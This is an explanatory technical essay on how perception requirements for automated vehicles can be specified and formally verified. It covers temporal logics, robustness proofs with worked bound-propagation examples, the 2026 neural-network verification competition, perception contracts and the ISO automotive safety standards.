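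Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, present a logic of this family, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. They cite the Tempe crash as a reason for their first requirement, that a newly detected object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. The part about keeping the class reads, with simpler variable names:

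□ ∀i@x. ( C(i) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀j. ( (n − x ≥ 1 ∧ j = i) ⇒ C(j) = C(i) ) )

The box □ means "in this frame and every later one", like the G in signal temporal logic. C(i) is the class of object *i*, or zero if it has no class yet. The notation @x stores the number of the frame in which the formula picks out object *i*, and *n* is the number of the current frame. So once an object has a class, any object with the same identifier in a later frame must have the same class.

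They checked the requirement on six frames, covering 0.2 seconds, from the public driving data set KITTI. These are the detector's outputs for object 2:

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Left and right edge of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479, 690 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493, 699 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511, 724 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493, 705 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551, 658 |
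| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506, 695 |

The cyclist's class changes to pedestrian in frame 2, which violates the requirement. The switch in frame 4 probably has a different cause, because the box is now half as wide and nearly coincides with the box that another object, a pedestrian, had in frame 3. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. A formula about classes therefore also tests the tracking, and a violation does not show whether classification or tracking failed.

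If the requirement is too strict, developers can relax it, for example by requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. The same logic can also express the requirements that a new object must still be there in the next two frames, or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. Many of these checks need no labels. The same software can also check labels drawn by people, and it found mismatches in KITTI's labels.

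"For all *i*" ranges over the objects in the list, so a pedestrian who never enters the list cannot cause a violation. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state as an assumption that the detector always detects objects. The rule that new objects must persist comes closest to a requirement on detection, since a pedestrian who flickers in and out of the list violates it. But Uber's software would have satisfied the class requirement if it had classified the woman in Tempe as a vehicle for the whole 5.6 seconds.

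### Attributes that training data should cover

A requirement can also apply to the training data. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) looked for pedestrian attributes that a data set should include. They collected words that often appear near "pedestrian" in Google Books, kept 135 that were close to it in meaning, and used a program to turn them into rules such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian does jaywalking". Other software extracted relations, such as a pedestrian carrying an umbrella, from 52,010 images in five data sets. The method is crude and also produced the incorrect rule "pedestrian has-a motorist".

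If *A* is the set of attributes and *D* the training set, the requirement is roughly:

∀a ∈ A. ∃x ∈ D. x shows a pedestrian with attribute a

Barzamini and colleagues compared the list with CityPersons, a data set of street scenes, and picked 2,797 images from the other four data sets to supply missing attributes. They trained on most of these and kept the rest for tuning and testing. A YOLO detector's mean average precision, a summary score between 0 and 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.27 on the test images.

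However, the same number of images picked at random raised the score to 0.25. Most of the gain therefore came from more images from more sources, and the mined attributes added perhaps 0.02. Even that estimate is biased upward, because 395 of the roughly 841 test images came from the pool that the researchers selected for its missing attributes, which favours the detector trained on that pool.

The attribute list may be more useful as a checklist for people who collect data. With it, they would have noticed early that wheelchair users were missing. But the list does not constrain the detector's output, and a data set can include wheelchair users and people at night but no wheelchair users at night.

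### Image damage that people tolerate

Engineers can measure how far an image can be degraded before people stop recognising the objects in it, even though they cannot turn human judgement into a formula for "pedestrian". Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base requirements on such measurements in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. For example, the software should recognise an object through frost or blur if people still can.

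They first need a scale for visible damage. Their measure Δv is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established score of how much visible information a changed image retains. To find out how much damage people tolerate, they showed images to about 2,000 participants for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. For each of eight kinds of damage, they looked for the value of Δv at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For artificial frost on ordinary photographs this was 0.84, which gives the requirement:

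accuracy on frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A companion requirement compares the network's answers before and after the damage, so it needs no correct labels. Its limit for frost is 0.91.

None of the 13 tested networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 99.57% to 99.07% under frost. On a data set of much smaller images, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

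These requirements concern only whether a picture contains a car. Pedestrian detection would need new experiments. The limits also depend on the images, and for the small images the frost limit was only 0.61. A more basic weakness is that each network is judged against its own performance. A pedestrian detector that misses three people in ten in clear weather meets the first requirement if it also misses three in ten through frost. Past the limit there is no requirement, even where lidar could detect a person whom nobody can see in the photograph.

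### Scenes that a simulator knows

A simulator offers a way around the missing definition, because it draws each picture from a list of what is in the scene. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, use this to write a requirement that covers missed pedestrians. Let *s* be the settings of a scene, such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian, *g* the simulator and *p* the perception function. Then g(s) is the picture, and p(g(s)) is what the perception function recovers from it. The requirement is:

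for every s in S: ‖ s − p(g(s)) ‖ ≤ ε

The recovered settings must match the true ones to within a tolerance ε. Developers can leave out settings that don't matter and compare only the number and positions of pedestrians. If the scene contains three people and the perception function reports two, the function violates the requirement. The formula covers every scene the simulator can draw, including those not yet drawn. Seshia and colleagues had proposed a related requirement, that scenes with similar contents must lead to similar outputs, but a detector that consistently misses the same people would satisfy it.

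Taken literally, the formula is too strict, because two scenes that differ only in a man hidden behind a van produce the same picture. The requirement should count only visible people, which is feasible because a simulator can track which pixels belong to which object.

Under this specification, a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings include a pedestrian. If its library has no wheelchair users, the requirement does not cover them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that the images must be realistic and varied enough for the result to carry over to real roads. Neither condition has a formal definition. A proof would also need the simulator in a form that a solver can process, which they leave to future work for realistic simulators.

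Their demonstration used black-and-white images of 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, in which any white pixel in the lower half was an obstacle. A solver proved that the network never missed an obstacle, which took about seven minutes for the largest images. By their count, there were 19,650 possible images of that size, so they could have tested every one.

### Specifying the whole car

The main reply to the argument that pedestrian detection can't be specified is that it doesn't need to be, because people want a car that doesn't hit anyone, and the minimum-distance formula in signal temporal logic already expresses that. Fainekos (2023), a researcher at Toyota, suggests in the talk *Testing "it" in an open world assumption* that verifying a machine-learning component may be an ill-defined problem unless the component serves a physical system, and that requirements on the whole system may be more suitable.

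The formula still needs exceptions, since a person can walk into the side of a slowly moving car. Fainekos considers "never crash" insufficient without an "unless" clause that states them. One attempt to supply them is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance is too short. In 1,000 simulated tests that Fainekos reports, 60% violated a simpler collision requirement but only 23% violated RSS. A tester who counted every collision as the car's fault would spend much of the time on crashes for which the car is not at fault under RSS.

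Suppose that engineers have settled the exceptions and want to derive a requirement for the detector. The car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and must stop one metre short of anyone in its path. It takes half a second to react, during which it travels 6.9 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres. Together with the one-metre margin, this makes 20 metres:

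for every person q in the car's path: dist(q) ≤ 20 m ⇒ q is in the object list

This is useful because it specifies how early the detector must report someone, which benchmark scores do not. But the left side of the arrow refers to people on the street, while the detector's input is an image. To check the requirement for an arbitrary image, a verifier would have to determine whether the image shows a person within 20 metres, and nobody has written a predicate for that. This problem does not arise on a test track, where the testers know the dummy's position.

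The requirement on the car also leaves open how to divide the work between its parts. A slower car can use a detector with a shorter range. A detector may lose a pedestrian for several frames and still report them in time, and some misses may have no effect. Many different detectors could therefore meet the same requirement on the car. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

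Fainekos gives an example of a requirement that connects perception errors to collisions. If, within the next second, the car's localisation error is large and the car fails to detect a visible object, then it must not crash within the next five seconds. Only a miss combined with a collision violates this requirement, so a program that searches for violations concentrates on dangerous misses. The requirement can be checked in simulation, where the true scene is known. It does not limit misses that are harmless in the simulated traffic but might be dangerous elsewhere.

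### Driving networks without an object list

The 20-metre requirement can be checked only if the system produces an object list. An end-to-end network such as Tesla's need not produce one, so there may be no box whose height a rule could limit and no class it could require to stay the same. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that training perception and control together can be much more efficient, but they keep the two separate because merging them makes safety properties harder to formulate.

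Developers can train an end-to-end network to output an object list as well as a trajectory. A requirement on that list protects pedestrians only if the driving depends on it. When the list and the trajectory both come from the same internal numbers, the network could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through that pedestrian. Waymo's design is in between, since its decoder receives embeddings along with the objects. Even a proof that the object list is always right would not establish how the car uses the embeddings.

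Requirements that compare outputs without naming objects still apply. For example, a developer could require that light frost on the camera change the planned braking by no more than a set amount. But some comparisons that work for detection fail for driving. A mirrored street scene contains the same pedestrians, but the correct trajectory is not mirrored, because the car must keep to the same side of the road. The requirement on the whole car also still applies, but with no interface inside the software, a verifier cannot split it into separate parts for perception and braking, and must consider sensor data, driving decisions and traffic together.

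### Official tests as short specifications

Test protocols list cases instead of giving general definitions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its first pedestrian protection results in September 2026. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* (2026) reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria for model year 2027. In these tests, child- and adult-sized dummy heads strike the bonnet and windscreen area, a dummy upper leg strikes the front edge of the bonnet, and a whole dummy lower limb strikes the bumper. The tests measure the risk of injury after a car hits someone, so a car without a camera could pass. NHTSA evaluates automatic braking for pedestrians separately, within the same ratings programme.

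A braking test can have the same form and include perception. Suppose that a protocol has a dummy cross the road at walking pace in front of a car driving at 20, 40 or 60 km/h, by day and by night. The specification is then:

for each run i from 1 to 6: the car does not touch the dummy

It is precise and applies to any design, including end-to-end networks. It uses a dummy in place of a pedestrian, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian is.

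Fainekos describes current testing practice as a table of this sort, with scenarios in the rows, parameter values in the columns, and a pass, fail or score in each cell. He considers it a good way to check whether a new software version is better than the old one, but asks how anyone knows that the chosen values are close enough together. Physics partly helps with speed, because a car that stops in time from 60 km/h will probably stop from 50 km/h if it detects the dummy at the same distance. But a pass with a dummy in grey trousers is weak evidence about a person in a reflective jacket, and a tester cannot place the two on a scale and try the values in between. Manufacturers can also tune their detectors to the dummy, which is much easier to recognise reliably than everyone who might cross a road.

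## Mathematical proofs about perception networks

A proof can cover every case in a range, including those between the tested cases in even a dense table of braking tests, but only if someone has stated the requirement precisely. For perception networks, researchers most often try to prove that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer, because they can state this requirement precisely without defining what a pedestrian is.

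### Robustness near one image and everywhere

An image *x* is a list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. A network *f* is locally robust at *x* if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 1/255, each value in an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels may rise or fall by at most one level. Verifiers usually replace f(x) on the right with the correct label, so that a network that gives x and x′ the same wrong label violates the property.

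Random noise is a poor way to look for violations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of provably robust networks, reports that many trained networks react to changes too small to see on a display, and that these changes can displace or collapse a detector's bounding boxes. Such a change may be so unusual that random noise never produces it.

Global robustness makes the same demand around every image:

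for all x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. A photograph of a pedestrian can be turned into one of an empty street in steps smaller than ε. A useful classifier must change its answer at some step, and the images before and after that step violate the robustness formula.

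A weaker global property is achievable. Let f(x) now stand for the network's scores for each class, and require

for all x and x′: ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length, and *L*, the Lipschitz constant, limits how strongly the network can amplify a change. Developers can build networks with a known *L* by restricting each layer. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) show in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that a correct answer then cannot change within a distance of m / (√2 · L), where *m* is the gap between the two highest scores. If "pedestrian" leads by 0.5 and L = 1, the distance is 0.35. This covers changing one pixel value by a third of its range, or changing all three million values of a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image by a twentieth of a brightness level each.

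### Bounding the output of a tiny network

For networks without a useful *L*, verifiers usually follow ranges of values through the layers, a method called bound propagation. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the original image has x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.6, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4]. The network reports a pedestrian if *y* exceeds 0.1, and the verifier must prove that it does for every input in these ranges.

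The simplest version, interval arithmetic, works out the smallest and largest value at each step:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so h₁ is in [0.2, 0.6].
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is in [0, 0.2].
- y therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

The true minimum of *y* is 0.2, so *y* does exceed 0.1, but a lower bound of 0 is too low to prove it. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x₁. Neuron h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.8, so they can't both be 0.2 at once.

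Tighter methods keep track of the inputs by bounding each neuron with a linear function of them. The input to h₁ is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. The input to h₂ may have either sign. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which gives

h₂ ≤ 0.5 · (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

and therefore

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 · (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.4

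As *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) explains, the verifier then minimizes this linear function over the box by taking the smallest x₁, because its coefficient is positive, and the largest x₂, because its coefficient is negative. The minimum is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.1, which is much better than 0 but just fails to show that *y* is strictly greater than 0.1.

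Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and y = 1 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.2. The two cases cover every input.

### What tighter bounds cost

A neuron whose input may have either sign doubles the number of possible cases, and 30 such neurons give more than a billion. Good verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the computation complete methods need in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes the exact problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every network. Incomplete methods use only the linear bounds, so they are much faster but fail to prove robustness for some images that are robust.

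The number of cases a method proves robust can be far lower than the number in which testing finds no violation. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) studies networks that locate key points on an object when part of the image is covered. With a loose limit on the position error, its method proved 199 of 200 cases robust. With the tightest limit, it proved only 10 of 97, although testing found no violation in 86 of them. The true number of robust cases under that limit could be anywhere from 10 to 86.

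### When the output is a list of boxes

A slight shift of a detector's box is harmless, so requiring the output to stay identical would be too strict. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, instead require the highest-scoring box to keep a minimum overlap *t* with the true box:

for all x′ in Ω(x): IoU(b(x′), b_true) ≥ t

Ω(x) is the set of altered images and b(x′) is the predicted box. Bound propagation gives a range for each edge of the box, and a further step turns these ranges into a bound on the intersection over union (IoU).

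Suppose the true box around a pedestrian runs from pixel 100 to pixel 140 horizontally. The verifier has shown that the predicted left edge stays in [100, 112] and the right edge in [140, 152], while the top and bottom are exact. The overlap is then between 28 and 40 pixels wide, and the predicted box is between 28 and 52 pixels wide. Interval arithmetic combines the narrowest overlap with the widest predicted box, giving an intersection over union of 28 / (40 + 52 − 28) = 0.44, below the usual threshold of 0.5. But these two values cannot occur together, because a box 52 pixels wide has its left edge at 100, and an overlap of 28 pixels requires that edge to be at 112.

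Cohen and colleagues avoid the error by noting that IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position. The worst box must then have every edge at one end of its range, so the verifier needs to check only those combinations. Here the worst box runs from 112 to 152, with an IoU of 28/52 = 0.54, and the proof succeeds.

They tested this on a small network that finds a runway in synthetic images of 256 × 256 pixels. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.0004, the exact calculation proved 97.2% of the boxes stable, against 25.0% for interval arithmetic on the IoU. At 0.0008, the exact calculation proved 27.8% stable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one 8-bit brightness level, so these neighbourhoods contain no other image that an 8-bit file could store. The method did better on uniform changes in brightness, proving two thirds of the boxes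 stable for shifts of two levels.

The runway network outputs one box, but most detectors output many and then suppress duplicates, which makes a proof harder. Suppose two boxes around a pedestrian have scores of 0.80 and 0.78. A tiny change to the image may reverse their order, so that the software keeps the worse-placed box and discards the better one. If two people stand close together, a small increase in the overlap between their boxes can make the software discard one person's box as a duplicate. A verifier has to account for every order of scores and every overlap that the ranges allow.

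This has limited proofs to small detectors. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) describe Nirala and Sarkar's certified runway detector, a modified YOLOv2 that works on crops of 128 × 128 pixels, and conclude that formal verification does not yet apply to large detectors and data sets. Their own detectors have a limited Lipschitz constant in most layers but not in the part that positions the boxes, so the paper gives no proof for them. In tests, however, they resisted attacks better than ordinary detectors. On the driving data set KITTI, one version's mean average precision fell from 74.7 on clean images to 69.0 under an attack on its classifications, while the ordinary version's fell from 78.7 to 35.1.

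Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, verify practical YOLO models by estimating one step instead of proving it. They estimate the range of the network's outputs from a distribution of altered images, then formally verify the duplicate suppression within that range, and refine the result where it is too loose. They target the dangerous error, an object that disappears from the list. Because they estimate the range, the guarantee is statistical and allows for rare exceptions.

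Classifying every pixel instead of drawing boxes avoids duplicate suppression. Massena and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to bound how many pixels can lose their correct label. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 340 correctly labelled pixels, and each keeps its label under any image change of length less than 0.1. Squared lengths add up, so a change of total length 1 can change the labels of at most 100 pixels (100 × 0.1² = 1), and at least 240 keep the label "pedestrian". The calculation is pessimistic, but it takes less than 0.1 seconds on street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

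### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at an international competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the 13 tools that competed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished close behind.

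These are the best results on six of the image benchmarks. "Refuted" means that a tool found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Network | What may change | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Shrunken YOLOv2, 52 × 52 pixels | All pixels, slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 100,000 parameters | Two input numbers | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | All pixels, by 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
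| Car at a given distance | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | Distance and four appearance settings | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 92% YOLO result is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark's designers replaced the backbone with a much smaller one and trained the network to resist attacks. The property requires at least one of the network's 845 candidate boxes in the raw output, before duplicate suppression, to keep predicting the object with enough confidence. The 92% is also hard to interpret because the benchmark's description does not give the size of the permitted changes to the input.

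The traffic sign networks were up to 96% accurate on German test signs, but no tool proved any of the 45 cases. In 36 of them, the winner found an altered image that the network misclassified. Network size alone does not explain this, because the winner proved every case for VGG-16, which is far larger. How a network is trained and how much of the image may change matter at least as much.

The car benchmark uses a simulator as the specification. The simulator is a trained image generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network recovers that distance. A proof covers every picture the generator can draw within a small range of settings.

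Training can make proofs easier, but at the expense of accuracy on ordinary images. Six image classifiers in the competition had this kind of training. One was right on 84% of ordinary test images, but its designers could prove that it was both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels on only 66%. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

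A proof can also be wrong because the software that produced it is faulty. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and the winner returned one. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tenth-placed tool reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

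### A learned input property for an Audi network

Robustness proofs start from one image, but engineers would rather prove a general statement such as "whenever the road bends sharply to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". The condition on steering is easy to write as an inequality. The condition on the road is not, because nobody can define a bend in terms of pixels, any more than they can define a pedestrian.

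In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, presented in 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to learn the missing part of the specification. They studied a network that Audi developed as a standby system, which computes the car's next waypoint and orientation directly from a camera image. People labelled images by whether the road bent to the right. The researchers then trained a small additional network, the characteriser, to reproduce those labels from the values of neurons near the end of Audi's network.

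This also made the proof smaller. Let *n* be the values at the chosen layer, h(n) the characteriser's answer and g(n) the output of Audi's remaining layers. The verifier has to show that

no n in S satisfies both h(n) = 1 and g(n) = "far left"

The verification doesn't have to cover the millions of pixels or the earlier layers. But it needs a set *S* of possible neuron values, and allowing every number would include values that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues took *S* from the training data. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 during training, they assumed that it would stay in that range on the road. For tighter bounds, they sometimes also recorded the differences between the values of neighbouring neurons.

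A monitor in the car checks the assumption by comparing the neuron values for each new image with *S*. If a value falls outside *S*, the proof no longer applies and the monitor raises a warning. The monitor can also serve as an OOD detector, since an unusual neuron value may mean the image is unlike the training data.

With this method they proved that the network would not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it would never suggest driving straight on, and suspected that the cause was the network itself. For vehicles in adjacent lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that was not needed to compute the waypoint. A similar property about pedestrians may therefore be hard to prove for a network that outputs only a path.

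The monitor cannot detect the characteriser's errors. Cheng and colleagues call γ the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it. If one image in five shows such a bend and the characteriser misses 5% of them, γ is 0.01, and the proof supports the claim with a probability of only 99%. Even that figure requires the network to have behaved safely on every training image the characteriser missed. The training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. So the specification again depends on labelled examples, though for a simpler task than the one Audi's network performs.

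### Perception contracts

Another approach is to assume a limit on perception errors and prove that the car is safe as long as the limit holds. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines this limit as a perception contract, which must meet two conditions. The contract must include every output the real perception function can produce, at least in a stated part of the environment. The vehicle must also remain within a set of safe states for every output the contract allows.

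Lane keeping shows how the proof works. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane of 3.5 metres may be up to 0.8 metres off centre. Let *d* be its offset and *e* the error in the offset that perception reports. In each control step the car corrects half of the reported offset, while wind and bumps push it by at most 0.2 metres, written *w*:

d_next = d − 0.5 · (d + e) + w = 0.5d − 0.5e + w

If the car starts within 0.8 metres of the centre, its next offset is at most 0.4 + 0.5|e| + 0.2 metres, which is no more than 0.8 metres when |e| ≤ 0.4. The same argument applies to every later step, so the car never leaves its lane as long as the perception error never exceeds 0.4 metres. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes related work that derives the weakest such assumption from the requirement on the whole system.

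The proof does not mention pixels, so it needs no definition of a lane marking. Researchers use data to check separately whether the camera software stays within 40 centimetres. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves a bound on the error, but only near the training data and only if the relation between images and positions is smooth enough.

Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, where perception estimates a position. A missed pedestrian can't be measured as an error in centimetres, but a contract could still limit how long a miss may last. In the earlier example, the emergency brake needed a detection by the time the person was 20 metres away at 50 km/h. The car travels another 2.8 metres during a miss of 0.2 seconds, so a contract that allows such a miss requires detection to start at 22.8 metres. Engineers could prove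 that the brakes suffice under this contract, but not that the detector finds everyone in time.

### How far a successful proof reaches

A robustness proof covers every image within a set distance of particular labelled images. For the competition's YOLO network, an image has 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 values. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰ possible images, and the proof covers all of them, which no test programme could do.

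However, these images are all nearly identical. The indoor benchmark allows camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond. The car moves 46 centimetres between two frames of a camera that takes 30 a second, so the next frame will almost never lie in the neighbourhood of the last one, let alone in that of an image someone labelled months before. A proof covers a person in dark clothes between two street lamps only if the data set contains practically that photograph and the network already recognises the person in it.

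If a network has a known Lipschitz constant, the car can compute a certificate for each new frame while driving, without a label. The certificate guarantees that the network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The Audi proof and perception contracts cover whole stretches of road, but they guarantee that the car is safe, or that the network avoids a certain output, only if the stated assumption about perception holds.

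### The case for proving it anyway

Cohen and colleagues call stability a minimal requirement for some confidence in a learned component. If invisible noise can make a detector miss a pedestrian, its good test results are less reassuring. A proof of stability rules out such failures for the images it covers. Aircraft certification gives companies a practical reason to seek these proofs. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark to the competition, regards checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions.

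Failed proofs are useful too. The 36 altered traffic signs are specific images that developers can inspect and train on. In the runway study, verification showed that the network became unstable when the aircraft was too far away, which suggested adding a safety net or improving the training. A pedestrian detector may well have a similar weakness with small, distant figures, and its developers would want to know at what distance it begins.

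The best argument for conditional proofs is that they turn a vague demand for good perception into a numerical limit on error. Before the lane-keeping proof, a tester could only report the average error. The proof shows that only errors above 40 centimetres matter, so the tester can use the test time to look for those.

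## How the safety standards replace a complete specification with iteration

Knowing that a lane-keeping error above 40 centimetres is dangerous helps only if engineers can deal with a detector that exceeds that limit. The car industry's safety standards offer a procedure. Engineers start with requirements they know are incomplete, build and test the detector, and use its failures to correct the requirements, the training data or the rest of the car. Then they test again. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out this process: ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to machine learning.

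### Faults measured against a description

Under ISO 26262, engineers describe what a function should do and then look for ways the electronics could deviate from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to show what this leaves out. If the description doesn't require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, so nobody derives a safety requirement for potholes. The paper sets out the safety method behind BMW's first "Level 3" system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away.

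ISO 26262 also expects engineers to resolve every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. The standard accepts a failure rate above zero only for random hardware failures, as Spanfelner and colleagues complained in 2012.

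The problem is smaller when a human is driving. Engineers can cap a lane-keeping assistant's steering force without using perception, and rely on the driver to correct the gentle errors that remain. A Level 3 car has no driver ready to do that within a second or two, so its safety depends much more on perception.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO does not intend it for airbags or stability control, because engineers already have well-established ways to check those.

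The central term is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of the specification or of the system's performance. For example, the specification may omit a rare road sign, or a sensor's range may be too short. An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the scenario, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

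For a missed pedestrian, the triggering condition might be a person in dark clothes crossing between two street lamps. The camera detector is weak at low contrast (the functional insufficiency), so it outputs no box, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The car drives on at 50 km/h (the hazardous behaviour) and hits the person unless they can get out of the way. Spelling out this chain of events shows engineers where they could break it. If the lidar detects the person and the car brakes, the camera's weakness remains but is no longer enough to cause harm by itself.

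ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | An unfamiliar stop sign, which the detector confuses with another stop sign |
| Hazardous | A person in dark clothes, whom the detector missed in tests | Anything dangerous that nobody has thought of or recorded |

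Testing and analysis turn unknown scenarios into known ones. Engineers can then make the known hazardous scenarios harmless, or at least rare enough, by improving the system, restricting its use, handing control to the driver or taking steps against misuse. After a change, they update the specification and repeat the analysis. The specification is therefore partly a product of the tests, whereas the classical V-model starts with it.

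To decide when the remaining risk is low enough, a manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target, which is a test result that would show the criterion is met, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO does not give values for X and Y, so the manufacturer has to supply and defend them.

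### A lifecycle for learned components

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full International Standard. The document applies this iterative approach to the learned component itself. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those on the car and describe the inputs for which they must hold. They set limits on output insufficiencies, such as missed objects, and use the safety requirements to set requirements for the training and test data. After training and testing, they analyse why the component failed where it did. They can revise any earlier step in response to this analysis or to failures found once the cars are on the road.

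ISO has listed the document as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, but marks two preliminary revision projects as abandoned.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives a worked example for a traffic-sign detector. It describes the input space semantically, as an operational design domain (ODD) in terms such as roads and weather, and syntactically, by properties of the data such as image size and resolution. Engineers begin with rough versions of both descriptions and add detail as they learn which features affect the detector.

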